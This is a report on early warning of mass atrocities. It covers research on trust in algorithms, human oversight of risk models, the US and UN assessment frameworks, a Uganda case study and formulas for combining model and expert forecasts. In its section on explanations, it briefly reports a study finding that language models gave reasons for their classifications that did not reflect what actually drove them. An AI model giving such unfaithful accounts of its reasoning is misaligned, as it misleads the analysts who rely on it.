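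But people do not necessarily distrust algorithms from the start. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and varied only whether they attributed it to an algorithm or to other people. They measured how far each person moved towards it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an analyst first puts Talvara's risk at 2 percent, then sees the model's estimate of 6 percent and settles on 3 percent, she has moved a quarter of the way toward the model and so given it a weight of 25 percent. When 202 people guessed a stranger's body weight from a photograph and then revised their guesses after seeing advice, they gave the advice an average weight of 45 percent if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30 percent if they thought it came from people.

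In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. The experiment included only 70 of these professionals, but they were more like early warning analysts than the participants in most of this research.

People are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its forecasts. In an experiment reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people forecast school students' percentile scores on a mathematics test. They could use a model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 percent of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged chose to use it, compared with 76 percent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 percent of those who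 could change half of the forecasts as much as they liked. In an online study with 816 people, 47 percent of those offered a fixed model chose to use it, compared with about 70 percent of those offered an adjustable one. It made little difference whether the limit was 10 percentiles or 2. People with some control also forecast more accurately overall, because more of them used the model.

Later studies only partly support this finding. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) tested the idea on a different prediction task and concluded that a sense of control may matter more than seeing how the model works. *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2024) partly confirmed the effect and reported problems in reproducing it. In that study, letting people choose the method for training the model reduced aversion, but letting them change its inputs did not. The Early Warning Project's online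 tool lets users change inputs, so it may help analysts explore an estimate without making them more willing to use it.

### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation), corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

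The effect of combining people with AI depended strongly on which was better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review used an AI system that was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. On detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent and the combination 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. On identifying birds, people alone scored 81 percent and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

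In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated their review for generative AI, which produces text or images. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the results, and checked small samples by hand. In October 2026 the analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The two reviews share almost no studies, which makes the pattern more convincing. However, the newer one excludes simple predictive models, so it applies more directly to an analyst using a chatbot than to one reading a risk estimate.

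An early warning office that now relies on its staff's judgement could therefore expect to benefit, on average, from using a model. It is less clear whether the office should let staff correct the model, because nobody has established whether country experts or models are better at forecasting mass killing. The answer may also depend on the task, since experts are probably better at judging whether a rating is out of date, and the model at comparing Talvara with 167 other countries.

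### From students to country analysts

The aircraft in these experiments had a correct identity, and in the easier rounds a careful participant could see it, so anyone who followed wrong advice there was ignoring visible evidence. An analyst deciding whether 6 percent is too high for Talvara has nothing similar to check, and may not learn much from the outcome two years later. This makes her task more like the harder rounds, which Kahn and colleagues left out of their main analysis because participants could not always verify the answer. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in those rounds. Analysts with little evidence of their own may therefore defer more than the cadets did.

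Early warning analysts also get very different feedback. Dietvorst's participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts with their true results within minutes, and many still misjudged which forecaster was better. An analyst sees a long run of flagged countries where no mass killing begins, and only an occasional onset. Aversion could well be stronger under those conditions, though no experiment described here has reproduced them.

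The results also depend on who takes part. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, gained less from AI than other people did, so experiments that rely on them may understate the benefits for professionals. The cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong advice, and the national security professionals gave algorithms too little weight. Two studies are limited evidence, but they suggest that experienced country analysts are more likely to dismiss a score than to follow it uncritically. A new or overstretched colleague covering 20 countries may instead trust the score too much.

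Analysts at work also face pressures that participants in an experiment with a small bonus do not. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, attribute intelligence failures partly to analysts' lack of time and data and partly to their attachment to existing ideas about the world. Lack of time would encourage an analyst to accept the score, while attachment to her own ideas would encourage her to reject it. Fear of blame could have either effect, depending on whether her superiors are more likely to blame her for ignoring the model or for raising a false alarm.

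### The evidence for safeguards

Analysts can write down their own judgement before they see the score. In the 2016 experiment, people who made their own forecasts without seeing the model's differed from it by 19 percentiles on average, while those who saw its forecast first differed by only 8. This suggests anchoring, which did no harm in that case because the model was good and seeing its forecasts prevented very large errors. Recording a first judgement preserves the analyst's independent opinion, which is valuable if she has information that is not in the model. But this does not prevent automation bias, since everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before receiving advice and many still switched to a wrong answer.

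A first judgement can also make people too stubborn. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only 30 to 35 percent of the way towards another person's advice, when going halfway would generally have been more accurate. An analyst who has committed to 2 percent may defend that figure instead of learning from the model's 6 percent. Her first judgement should therefore be a private note that she expects to revise. The office should also collect it before the ranking comes out, although she may already be anchored to last year's published estimate.

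Requiring analysts to give written reasons for an override (a recorded decision to depart from the model's estimate or ranking) might help, but these experiments provide no direct evidence that it does. The requirement might discourage analysts from changing a result merely because it looks odd. It might also discourage justified changes, because approving the model's figure would be less work. An office can reduce that risk by asking for a sentence of reasoning whether the analyst accepts the figure or changes it.

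The nearest tested alternative is to limit how far people can change the model's estimate. Dietvorst and colleagues report that limited adjustments led to better forecasts than unlimited ones once people had received feedback. But a limit would be dangerous in early warning. If analysts could move Talvara's estimate by only two percentage points, an analyst who learned that a militia had drawn up lists of victims could raise it only from 6 to 8 percent.

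In the 2024 review, displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Disclosing a model's errors may also put people off using it. Most participants in the 2015 studies chose the model when they knew nothing about its performance. In the 2016 studies, when participants learned the model's average error before choosing, only 32 percent in the first study and 47 percent in the online one chose the fixed model. The tasks and participants differed between the two sets of studies, so this comparison is only weak evidence. An office should still disclose how often its model is wrong, along with the equivalent figure for the human alternative if it has one.

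The evidence on explanations is mixed. They had no significant effect in the 2024 review. In the 2026 analysis, they were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that oversimplified or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, and that requiring people to verify the output themselves works better.

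An explanation may even be false. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) tested small language models on reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon, and found that the reasons the models gave for their classifications did not reflect what had driven those classifications. A logistic regression does not have this problem, because its coefficients show exactly how it reached 6 percent. But an exact account of the calculation can still persuade an analyst to accept an estimate based on a wrong rating.

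Training on the model's past errors, such as the onsets it missed, is the safeguard most likely to backfire, because it could lead analysts to ignore the model. Seeing errors put Dietvorst's participants off a better model, and those who also saw the human errors were still among the least likely to choose it. It would probably be better to show analysts the whole record, including the model's hits and the experts' own misses, and to concentrate on errors they can recognise in advance, such as those caused by old data. A short general course on AI may not help much either. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with a moderate background in AI relied on its advice most, though the study did not test training.

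The case for a second reader is also indirect. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, and Logg and colleagues found a similar difference. A colleague with no stake in the first analyst's judgement may therefore be fairer to the model. She adds much less if she sees the first analyst's conclusion before forming her own, because she may then repeat the same mistake. The office also has to pay for her time, so it may want to reserve second readings for large overrides and a few randomly chosen approvals.

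### What a real check needs

Suppose a foreign ministry requires an official to approve the yearly ranking before it goes to the committee. She has four hours to review 168 countries, which is less than a minute and a half for each. She sees the scores but not the data behind them, and can only approve the whole list or send it back. If she thinks one country is ranked too low, she has to hold up the other 167 to say so. She will nearly always approve the list, so the committee will get the model's ranking unchanged. The committee may also trust the ranking more because an official has approved it.

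Giving her the power to change the list does not guarantee an improvement. Let e be the share of entries that are seriously wrong, d the chance that she corrects a wrong entry, and w the chance that she spoils a sound one. If a good correction is worth as much as a bad one costs, her review improves the list only when:

e × d > (1 − e) × w

Suppose the model gets four of 30 entries wrong. If she corrects half of those and spoils one in ten of the other 26, she fixes two entries and damages between two and three, so the list would have been slightly better without her. To improve it, she would have to spoil fewer than about 8 percent of the correct entries.

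She therefore needs information that the model lacks, such as recent reports in the local language or the advice of someone who knows the country. She also needs to see the date of the data, the ratings behind the estimate and the variables that contributed most. Otherwise she can only compare the score with her general impression of the country, and has no good way to tell whether a surprising score is a mistake.

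She needs enough time to use that information. At two working days per country, 30 countries would take her about three months. If she has only two weeks, she can examine five countries properly, and the committee should know which five.

An analyst with authority can change one country's assessment, or attach a dissent that reaches the committee, without the model builders' permission. Her superiors also have to accept that some of her changes will turn out badly. If the office's procedures require staff to follow the score, the resulting errors are the institution's responsibility, as Kahn and colleagues point out, and training individual analysts to resist automation bias won't prevent them. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend treating a model's output as one data point to compare with others, not as finished intelligence.

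It may be better still for the person and the model to answer different questions. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this was only an association. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned the parts in advance. In early warning, the model could select the countries that deserve attention, and analysts could spend their time finding out what is happening there.

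## Assessing a flagged country in depth

Suppose a foreign ministry has time to examine five countries properly, and Talvara is one of them. A team then has to turn the country's 6 percent risk estimate into something a diplomat can use. It writes a qualitative assessment, which is a structured analysis of who might attack whom, why, by what means, and what has held them back so far. Two well-known frameworks for these assessments, one from the US government and one from the United Nations, list what analysts should look for but don't produce a probability.

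### The US framework

The U.S. State Department and USAID's *Atrocity Assessment Framework* (2015) is a nine-page supplement to their existing methods for analysing conflicts in general. The government revised and renamed it the Atrocity Risk Assessment Framework in 2022. In a statement on ReliefWeb, the Holocaust Memorial Museum describes the framework as guidance for the in-depth analysis that countries near the top of the museum's ranking should receive.

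In the 2015 version, analysts start with the people who might carry out an attack. They name an organisation, such as the Interahamwe militia, rather than an ethnic group, such as Rwanda's Hutu. They also distinguish between the leaders who plan violence, the officials who pass on orders, and the soldiers or civilians who do the killing, because different things may deter each group. In Talvara, the mayor can influence the young men, but perhaps not the militia leaders.

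Analysts then ask what the potential perpetrators want. Some see a community's existence as a threat, and according to the framework, protecting civilians may then require defeating the perpetrators outright. Others use violence for another goal, such as taking land, looting or defeating an insurgency, and may change methods if the consequences of killing become too severe for them. An analyst who mistakes the first group for the second could recommend sanctions that will not change the perpetrators' behavior. Motives are hard to determine, according to the framework, and often differ between leaders and followers.

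Perpetrators also need weapons, money, recruits and organisation. An army already at war has most of these, but a group without them has to mobilise people, often by spreading fear of the target group and silencing moderates, so its preparations are easier to notice.

Analysts next identify the civilians at risk, who may share an ethnicity, a religion, a presumed political loyalty, a livelihood or just a location. They look for especially vulnerable people within the group, such as the displaced, and consider how the group might protect itself, for example by fleeing, documenting abuses or building alliances with moderates on the other side. Some members may also take up arms and commit atrocities themselves.

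Outsiders also affect the risk. "Enablers" supply perpetrators with weapons, training or political support, while "disablers", such as religious leaders, courts, neighbouring states or peacekeepers, obstruct them. Foreign governments can become enablers unintentionally, for instance by pressing for an election at a dangerous moment. The framework also covers grievances and "resiliencies", meaning relationships and institutions that help people settle disputes without violence. Resiliencies can include exhaustion after an earlier war and an economy that depends on the threatened community.

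The last elements concern timing. A trigger is a striking event that sets off violence, such as an assassination or a coup. A window of risk is a change that makes an attack easier or more tempting, such as an election or a crisis elsewhere that distracts powers that might intervene. A window of opportunity is a change that makes prevention easier, such as a ceasefire or the arrival of peacekeepers. One event can be both a window of risk and a window of opportunity. If the militia leaders in Talvara fell out with each other, a mediator might win over one faction, or the most extreme faction might attack on its own.

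A finished assessment contains three to five "atrocity dynamics", along with plausible scenarios, developments to monitor, and recommendations. Each dynamic connects an actor, a grievance or restraint the actor can use to mobilise people, and a trigger or window of opportunity. One dynamic for Talvara might be that militia leaders use anger over the coup attempt to turn young men against a community they call traitors, and that the postponed election gives them an opening.

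The scenarios need not be the most likely outcomes. The U.S. Institute of Peace's *Preventing Genocide* explains that they give analysts signs to watch for in a particular country. A team that has worked out how an attack in Talvara would begin knows to check whether the mayor is still in office, which is a more specific sign than "rising tension," a description that would apply almost anywhere.

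### The UN framework

The United Nations' *Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (2014) consists of 14 risk factors, each with more specific indicators. Eight of the factors apply to all atrocity crimes, and the other six each apply to only one kind.

| Crime | Risk factors |
|---|---|
| All atrocity crimes | Armed conflict or other instability; a record of serious violations; weak state structures; motives or incentives; capacity to commit the crimes; absence of mitigating factors; enabling circumstances or preparatory action; triggering factors |
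| Genocide | Tension between groups or discrimination against protected groups; signs of an intent to destroy such a group |
| Crimes against humanity | Signs of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians; signs of a plan or policy to attack them |
| War crimes | Serious threats to people protected by the laws of war; serious threats to humanitarian or peacekeeping operations |

The common factors largely overlap with the US framework and differ mainly in how analysts use them. The UN list is easy to apply repeatedly, so an office can compare Talvara in March and September. It is also tied to legal definitions, which helps diplomats who want to remind a government of its obligations, and it covers crimes such as torture and deportation that might never count towards a mass killing.

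The UN framework doesn't weight its 14 factors, so ticking ten of them for Talvara would show only that the country is troubled, which the ministry already knew. The US framework does more to encourage analysts to explain how the factors would combine, although a plausible explanation can still be wrong.

### Choosing and studying Uganda

In *An Uncertain Future*, Landau (2024) assessed the risk of mass atrocities in Uganda over the following one to two years, using concepts and research questions from the revised US framework. The study was the sixth in the Early Warning Project's series of country reports. Uganda ranked 13th for 2023–24, with a 3.0 percent chance of a new mass killing. It had repeatedly been on the edge of the project's high-risk list but had received little attention from policymakers.

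The museum chooses countries partly by risk. It also considers whether its staff can do rigorous fieldwork or already know the country, whether they can work with the people at risk, and whether the danger gets less attention than it should. These criteria are sensible but favour countries that researchers can enter. North Korea would be a poor candidate, even though scarce information makes its statistical estimate especially doubtful.

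The research in Uganda ran from August to December 2023, followed by expert consultations and more reading in 2024. The lead researcher was Ashad Sentongo, a specialist in atrocity prevention who died during his fellowship at the museum. Interviewees included youth leaders, local officials, people from civil society and a member of the country's Inter-Religious Council. The methodology section omits the number of interviews and how the team chose interviewees, so readers cannot judge how far the quotations represent wider opinion.

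Landau separates long-standing risk factors from recent ones. The long-standing ones were past atrocities, exclusion of some ethnic and regional groups, mismanagement of land, unpunished abuses and doubts about the state's legitimacy. As an example of exclusion, people from the west made up about 26 percent of the population but held 40 percent of top public service jobs. The recent factors were growing restrictions on civil society, political violence since the last election cycle, and uncertainty about who would succeed President Yoweri Museveni, who was 80 and had ruled for 38 years. After the arrest of the opposition candidate Robert Kyagulanyi, the musician known as Bobi Wine, in November 2020, riots broke out and security forces killed at least 54 people.

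State forces are the main perpetrators in all three of the study's scenarios, because no other group could kill on such a scale.

| Scenario | Civilians most at risk | What might set it off |
|---|---|---|
| A: repression escalates | Presumed opposition supporters, especially ethnic Baganda and young people in the central region | Mass protests, perhaps after an attack on an opposition or traditional leader |
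| B: an illegitimate transition | People thought to oppose a transfer of power to the president's son or another controversial figure | Mass protests and a split in the ruling party or army |
| C: the state fights armed groups | People thought to support those groups | A surprising attack or a growth in the groups' strength |

Landau lists what could change these scenarios, including the tactics of the security forces, the role of neighbouring countries and whether violence would spread beyond the capital. Religious leaders, traditional rulers and foreign donors, whose grants and loans covered more than 40 percent of the national budget, could act as restraints. Religious leaders are a more convincing restraint than a general hope for dialogue because they had brought rival politicians together during the previous election.

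The study describes its scenarios as worst cases that are less likely than other outcomes, and gives none of them a probability. It justifies them partly with research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people dismiss an event as very unlikely if they cannot picture how it would happen. But they also documented an opposite error, in which people often judge a detailed story more probable than a less detailed version of it, although adding details cannot make a story more probable.

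In Scenario B, for example, suppose there was a 20 percent chance that Museveni would hand power to his son within two years, a 50 percent chance that huge protests would follow, and a 10 percent chance that the state would then kill civilians on a large scale. With these invented figures, the whole sequence would have a 1 percent chance (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1), however vividly someone described it. An office that writes scenarios should therefore attach at least a rough probability to each one, because readers will otherwise supply their own.

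### Uganda after the report

Museveni won a seventh term in January 2026 with about 72 percent of the vote (Oelofse, 2026, *Uganda's election ends with another term for Museveni*). The authorities had cut off the internet. Museveni's son, General Muhoozi Kainerugaba, who commands the army, said that the authorities had killed 30 opposition supporters and detained 2,000 (Reuters, 2026, *Uganda detains 2,000 opposition supporters, kills 30 after disputed election*). Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that soldiers had besieged Kyagulanyi's home and that the authorities had forcibly disappeared two senior members of his party.

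Scenario A correctly identified the perpetrators, the targets and the occasion, but these were not difficult to forecast because much the same had happened around the previous election. The reported deaths were far below the 1,000 needed for a mass killing, although the figure comes from the commander of the forces involved, and a blackout makes deaths hard to count. The attack on an opposition leader took place, but apparently without the sustained mass protests on which the scenario depended.

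The study is hard to score more precisely. Landau thought large-scale violence was unlikely if Museveni won again, unless there was more fraud than before or an attack on the opposition. Kyagulanyi alleged widespread fraud, and soldiers surrounded his house, so the forecast would have been consistent with events whether or not large-scale violence followed.

Scenario B has become more relevant since then. By July 2026 the general had ordered the closure of leading independent media and the arrest of opposition figures, and had moved against officials tied to a former speaker of parliament once seen as an obstacle to his succession (Africa Confidential, *A rift in the First Family*, 2026). His brother-in-law criticised the crackdown, which suggests the kind of split at the top that Landau had described. On 17 November the general said he would run for president, though his party had not formally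 endorsed him (Ncube, *Uganda Army Chief Vows to Run for President*, 2026). The study's two-year horizon had ended a few weeks earlier, and Uganda was not in the Early Warning Project's top 30 for 2025–26. An analyst following only the ranking might have stopped watching Uganda just as the succession struggle intensified.

It is also unclear whether the study changed anyone's behaviour. The Council on Foreign Relations cited it in a 2025 commentary on the general's threats, so specialists were reading it. Many of its recommendations, including better police training and access for election observers, were for the Ugandan government. These may be the right demands, but the study named that government's forces as the likely perpetrators. Donors seemed a more promising audience, but *Uganda's 2026 Elections*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a government less sensitive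 to foreign criticism than when it depended more on aid.

### What practitioners said of the US framework

In June 2021 the museum brought together researchers, officials and civil society representatives with experience of the 2015 framework. The participants liked the framework's focus on perpetrators, targets and triggers, and found the scenarios and lists of developments to monitor useful in practice. They also valued the windows of opportunity, which let an analyst tie a recommendation to a particular moment. The published summary in Zapata and colleagues does not name the speakers.

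Their main example was Burundi, where violence broke out in 2015 after the president decided to seek a third term. One participant recalled that an assessment had already listed what to watch for, so the US government could distribute resources faster, including extra support for civil society groups. Another said that constant contact with the State Department and the National Security Council during the analysis made Burundi, which Washington usually neglected, a much higher priority.

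This is the most concrete account of the framework making a difference, but it was recalled six years later. The summary does not give the number of days saved or show that the extra money protected anyone. The second participant's explanation also suggests that the analysts' phone calls may have mattered as much as the framework.

The most common complaint was that the framework explains how to analyse risk but gives little help in choosing what to do about it, which is what policymakers most want to know. Users were also unsure how to combine it with ordinary conflict assessments. One researcher proposed shifting the focus from the risk to the window for prevention, so that analysts would compare possible responses and their chances of success. The U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *A Strategic Framework for Helping Prevent Mass Atrocities* has since partly filled this gap by setting out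 four general strategies: dissuade potential perpetrators, reduce their capacity, protect civilians, or facilitate a political transition. In Talvara, a mediator would be a way to dissuade perpetrators and an early evacuation plan a way to protect civilians, and the two need different budgets and people.

One participant warned that researchers in closer contact with policymakers may feel pressure to revise their analysis to appeal to them. For example, an analyst who needs a ministry's cooperation might play down the role of an allied government. The team can reduce that risk by recording its findings before discussing policy options.

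Governments named as possible perpetrators often react badly, and the participants said that they and their allies may denounce the assessment or accuse foreigners of interfering. One participant, who had seen how hard it was to get the framework accepted in Jakarta, suggested softer terms. Others recommended translating the assessment, sharing sensitive findings privately, and perhaps leaving out the words "genocide" and "mass atrocities".

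A private, carefully worded assessment may keep a conversation with the government going and draw less attention to the people who contributed. But the threatened community will not see it, and officials can ignore it without embarrassment. The participants thought the choice depended on the country, the researchers and the findings. One possible compromise is to publish the general analysis and give the names of commanders or particular villages only to people who can act on them.

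### Local analysts and the risks they run

Local people can take part as authors, researchers, interviewees or readers of a draft. Arsène Brice Bado, a local analyst, co-wrote the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's 2019 study of Côte d'Ivoire, then wrote a follow-up through a peace research centre just before the 2020 election. In Uganda, Sentongo led the research, and three outside readers commented on an early draft.

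An author can weigh the danger of putting her name on a report, but an interviewee has less control because she does not know which of her words the team will publish or who will read them. Landau found that Ugandans feared the authorities would arrest or even kill them if they spoke out against restrictions. The study identifies interviewees only by role, date and sometimes place, as in "a youth leader in Kampala" on 23 August 2023. The museum also takes sole responsibility for the contents, which may direct some of a government's anger away from the contributors.

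That protects interviewees only partly. A member of a named religious council is easier to identify than one of Kampala's many youth leaders. Someone who knows where the researchers went on a given day could use the exact date to narrow the possibilities further. Giving only the month would remove almost nothing useful to readers.

The danger to a source can also grow after publication. A comment about General Muhoozi's ambitions that seemed safe enough in 2023 could have serious consequences three years later. On the night of 27 June 2026, soldiers sealed off the Kampala headquarters of the Nation Media Group (Bart 2026, *En Ouganda, succession rime avec répression*). The authorities also held Muwanga Kivumbi, an opposition politician, in secret for 19 days and then charged him, apparently because he had criticised the general (Human Rights Watch 2026, *Uganda*).

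Before its first interview, a team visiting Talvara should decide how to protect the people it speaks to. It can store names separately from notes, delete what it does not need, and ask each person which details they are comfortable having published. It should ask again before publication, because conditions may have changed. Some information will be too dangerous to use even without a name, for instance if only two people were at the meeting where a commander gave an order. The committee may then have to accept a vaguer report.

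### Who still does this work, and what it costs

Before 2025, the US government was a major user of its own framework. Between May 2022 and April 2023, US teams visited pilot countries, used the framework to identify the most likely atrocity scenarios and drew up policy recommendations. The Prevention and Protection Working Group (2022), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted staff across all US agencies to make such assessments regularly.

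In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID and abolished the State Department's Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, the two bodies that had written the framework together. Anyone can still use the document, but the government lost the offices most likely to apply it and act on the results. Because official assessments were usually internal, outsiders cannot easily tell whether any US office still makes them. The closures probably also make it harder to repeat the quick support for civil society that the participant described in Burundi.

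Organisations outside the government have continued to assess countries. The working group published an assessment of South Sudan on the Alliance for Peacebuilding's website, with scenarios, indicators and possible responses. In May 2026 the Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2026) assessed Bangladesh, citing both the UN framework and the museum's ranking. These groups can supply the analysis, but they have no embassies to follow it up and cannot offer or withhold government aid.

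The Uganda study gives some idea of the effort involved. It took five months of research in the country and was published about ten months later, in October 2024. Besides Landau and Sentongo, the acknowledgements list four current or former staff and interns and the three outside readers. The report gives no budget. The project's six country studies came out between November 2016 and October 2024, and at that pace the museum would need about 40 years to cover a single top-30 list.

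The museum has also published shorter assessments, including briefs on particular countries and summaries of expert meetings, such as one on Cameroon in 2021. A ministry could use such a meeting to decide which of its five countries needs a field visit, though the participants would mostly be people who can travel or speak openly. For Talvara, three weeks of interviews by two people would take six weeks of staff time, plus preparation and writing. That is feasible for one country, but it leaves little time to check whether the mayor's account is true.

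## Putting a statistical estimate and expert judgement together

When the team returns from Talvara, the ministry has a probability from the model and a written account from its own staff. The committee needs one judgement that uses both. Staff can reach it by discussing the evidence or by using a formula. To use a formula, they have to state how strong the new evidence is and how much of it the model already includes, two things people easily leave out of a discussion.

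### Discussion and limited adjustment

The European Union starts with the ranking from its Global Conflict Risk Index, adds intelligence and diplomatic reporting, and has senior managers choose the priority countries. Bressan (2024), in *The power and limits of data for peace*, considers this a good example of using both kinds of evidence, but wants analysts to be more disciplined and give their judgements as percentages. Anyone can check a model's numbers against what happened, but analysts rarely have to state their judgements in comparable terms, so a decision may depend on who argues best. Some analysts reply that the only threshold that matters is "more likely than not", but that standard would almost never lead anyone to warn of a mass killing, because only four countries had estimates above 10 percent in 2024–25.

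People in a discussion may also compare numbers that mean different things. According to Bressan, the developers of the EU's models deliberately made them more likely to raise false alarms than to underestimate a risk. This is sensible for drawing up a watch list, but an official who treats such a score as a neutral probability and averages it with an analyst's best estimate will get a result that is too high.

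With bounded adjustment, analysts start from the model's estimate and may change it only within a set limit. A strict limit would also block justified changes, so an office could instead require a review of any change that exceeds it. For example, an analyst could double or halve a country's odds on her own authority but would need a second reader for a larger change. The same rule can apply to countries at different levels of risk, since doubling the odds raises a probability of 5 percent to about 9.5 percent and one of 0.5 percent to about 1 percent.

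### Updating the model's odds

Suppose the next edition of the ranking puts Talvara at 5 percent, and the team reports that militia leaders have begun to call one community traitors. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if an onset is coming) / P(evidence, if none is coming)

If the team would find such talk in 60 percent of countries like Talvara where a mass killing was about to begin, and in 20 percent of those where none was, the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.053 (0.05/0.95) by 3 gives odds of 0.158, or a probability of about 14 percent, so a mass killing remains unlikely even with this evidence.

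Suppose the team had looked for such talk and found none. A team would find none in 40 percent of the countries heading for an onset and 80 percent of the others, a ratio of one half, so Talvara's estimate should fall to about 2.6 percent. An office that raises its estimates on bad news but never lowers them on good news will overstate the risk wherever it sends a team.

The ratio is itself a judgement, since nobody has a worldwide dataset on dangerous speech to calculate it from. A specialist who thinks it lies between 2 and 5 should report a range of about 10 to 21 percent. Tetlock proposed asking specialists for such ratios instead of a final probability.

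The 14 percent is correct only if the model contained none of this evidence. But the 5 percent already reflects the coup attempt and the repression, and talk of traitors often accompanies both. An analyst who applies the full ratio counts part of the evidence twice. If the model already contains half of it, the remaining ratio is the square root of 3, about 1.7, and the estimate is about 8 percent. The square root is the right half because likelihood ratios multiply, so two pieces of evidence worth √3 each are together worth 3. If the model already contains a share s of the evidence, the analyst should use:

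remaining ratio = (likelihood ratio)^(1 − s)

Nobody can measure s precisely, but an analyst can often do without it. She can ask a specialist to consider only countries that have also had a coup attempt and similar repression, and to estimate how much more common such talk is before an onset than when no onset follows. That estimate already accounts for the overlap.

Double counting also happens when several reports share a source. Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the estimated risk for Talvara from 5 to 59 percent. If all three come from one trader in the market, the analyst should count them as one piece of evidence, which raises the estimate to only 14 percent.

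### Averaging two probabilities

A specialist may offer a probability of her own instead of a ratio. Let pₘ be the model's estimate, pₑ the expert's and w the weight on the expert. The linear average is:

p = w pₑ + (1 − w) pₘ

The log-odds average applies the same weights to the logarithms of the odds:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = w ln[pₑ/(1 − pₑ)] + (1 − w) ln[pₘ/(1 − pₘ)]

If the model's estimate for Talvara is 5 percent and the specialist's is 20 percent, equal weights produce a linear average of 12.5 percent and a log-odds average of about 10 percent.

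The linear average works well when one of the two may be mistaken. For example, the right estimate might be 5 percent if the team's main informant made up his story and 20 percent if he didn't. If those two possibilities are equally likely, the right combined estimate is 12.5 percent. The log-odds average suits two people, or a person and a model, who have read much the same evidence and disagree about how much it matters. It treats a rise from 5 to 10 percent as about as large as one from 10 to 20, which makes sense for rare events. However, it gives a lot of weight to very low forecasts. Averaging 20 percent with 0.1 percent gives 10 percent linearly but only 1.6 percent in log-odds, and a single forecast of exactly zero makes the combined forecast zero. Martin replaced forecasts of 0 and 100 percent with 0.1 and 99.9 percent before combining them.

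Both averages fall between the two estimates, but if the model and the specialist have found separate reasons for concern, the right answer is higher than either. If both began from the average risk of 1.6 percent and then used entirely different evidence, the rule would be:

combined odds = (model's odds × expert's odds) / average odds

For 5 and 20 percent, this gives about 45 percent. That is too high to report for Talvara, because the specialist certainly knows about the coup attempt, which the model also uses. The combined figure could be anywhere from 10 to 45 percent, depending on how much the evidence behind the two estimates overlaps, so it is worth taking an hour to find out what the specialist's 20 percent is based on.

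Forecasting tournaments often deal with this by "extremising" the average, which means pushing it away from 50 percent. Martin used this formula with a = 1.5:

extremised p = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

The formula raises an average of 80 percent to 89 percent, which is reasonable if many people have independently concluded that something will probably happen. For Talvara it would be a mistake, because it would lower 12.5 percent to 5 percent and so erase the specialist's warning, even though 12.5 percent is already far above the average risk.

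The choice of w remains. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive the best weight for a new forecaster who joins an existing one, if the aim is to minimise squared error:

w = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

Here g is the existing forecast, f is the new one, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and E means the average over many questions. The weight is large if the existing forecast tends to be too low when the new forecast is above it and too high when the new forecast is below it. The new forecast doesn't have to be more accurate than the existing one, so a country specialist who is less accurate than the model overall could still improve the model's forecast.

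An office needs a long record of forecasts and outcomes to estimate the weight w. The system that Tiwari and colleagues built does not adjust the existing forecast until it has 150 questions with known answers. An early warning office could collect 150 country forecasts in a year, but only about two of them would end in an onset, so for now it would have to choose the weight by judgement. Equal weights are easy to defend.

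### Feeding expert ratings into the model

Experts' answers can also become variables in the model, as V-Dem's country ratings already are. Each year an office could ask specialists the same question about every country, such as how actively militias are recruiting, on a scale from 1 to 5, and add the answers to the regression. The coefficient on these answers would measure what they add to the other variables, so the regression would account for double counting.

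Expert ratings are difficult to add to the model because it learns from past decades, when nobody collected them. Specialists who now rated recruitment in Rwanda in 1993 would know what happened in 1994. An office that started collecting ratings this year would need more than 15 years to observe 33 onsets, the number in the Early Warning Project's back-test.

### Independent judgements and structured elicitation

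A second forecast adds less if the forecaster has already seen the first. When Tiwari and colleagues showed a language model the existing forecast before asking for its own, the potential improvement from combining the two fell by about half. Even forecasters who never see each other's answers can make forecasts too similar for combining them to help much. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that many leading language models make highly correlated predictions, so adding forecasts from the same or similar models has limited value. The same is probably true of specialists who rely on the same newsletters and briefings.

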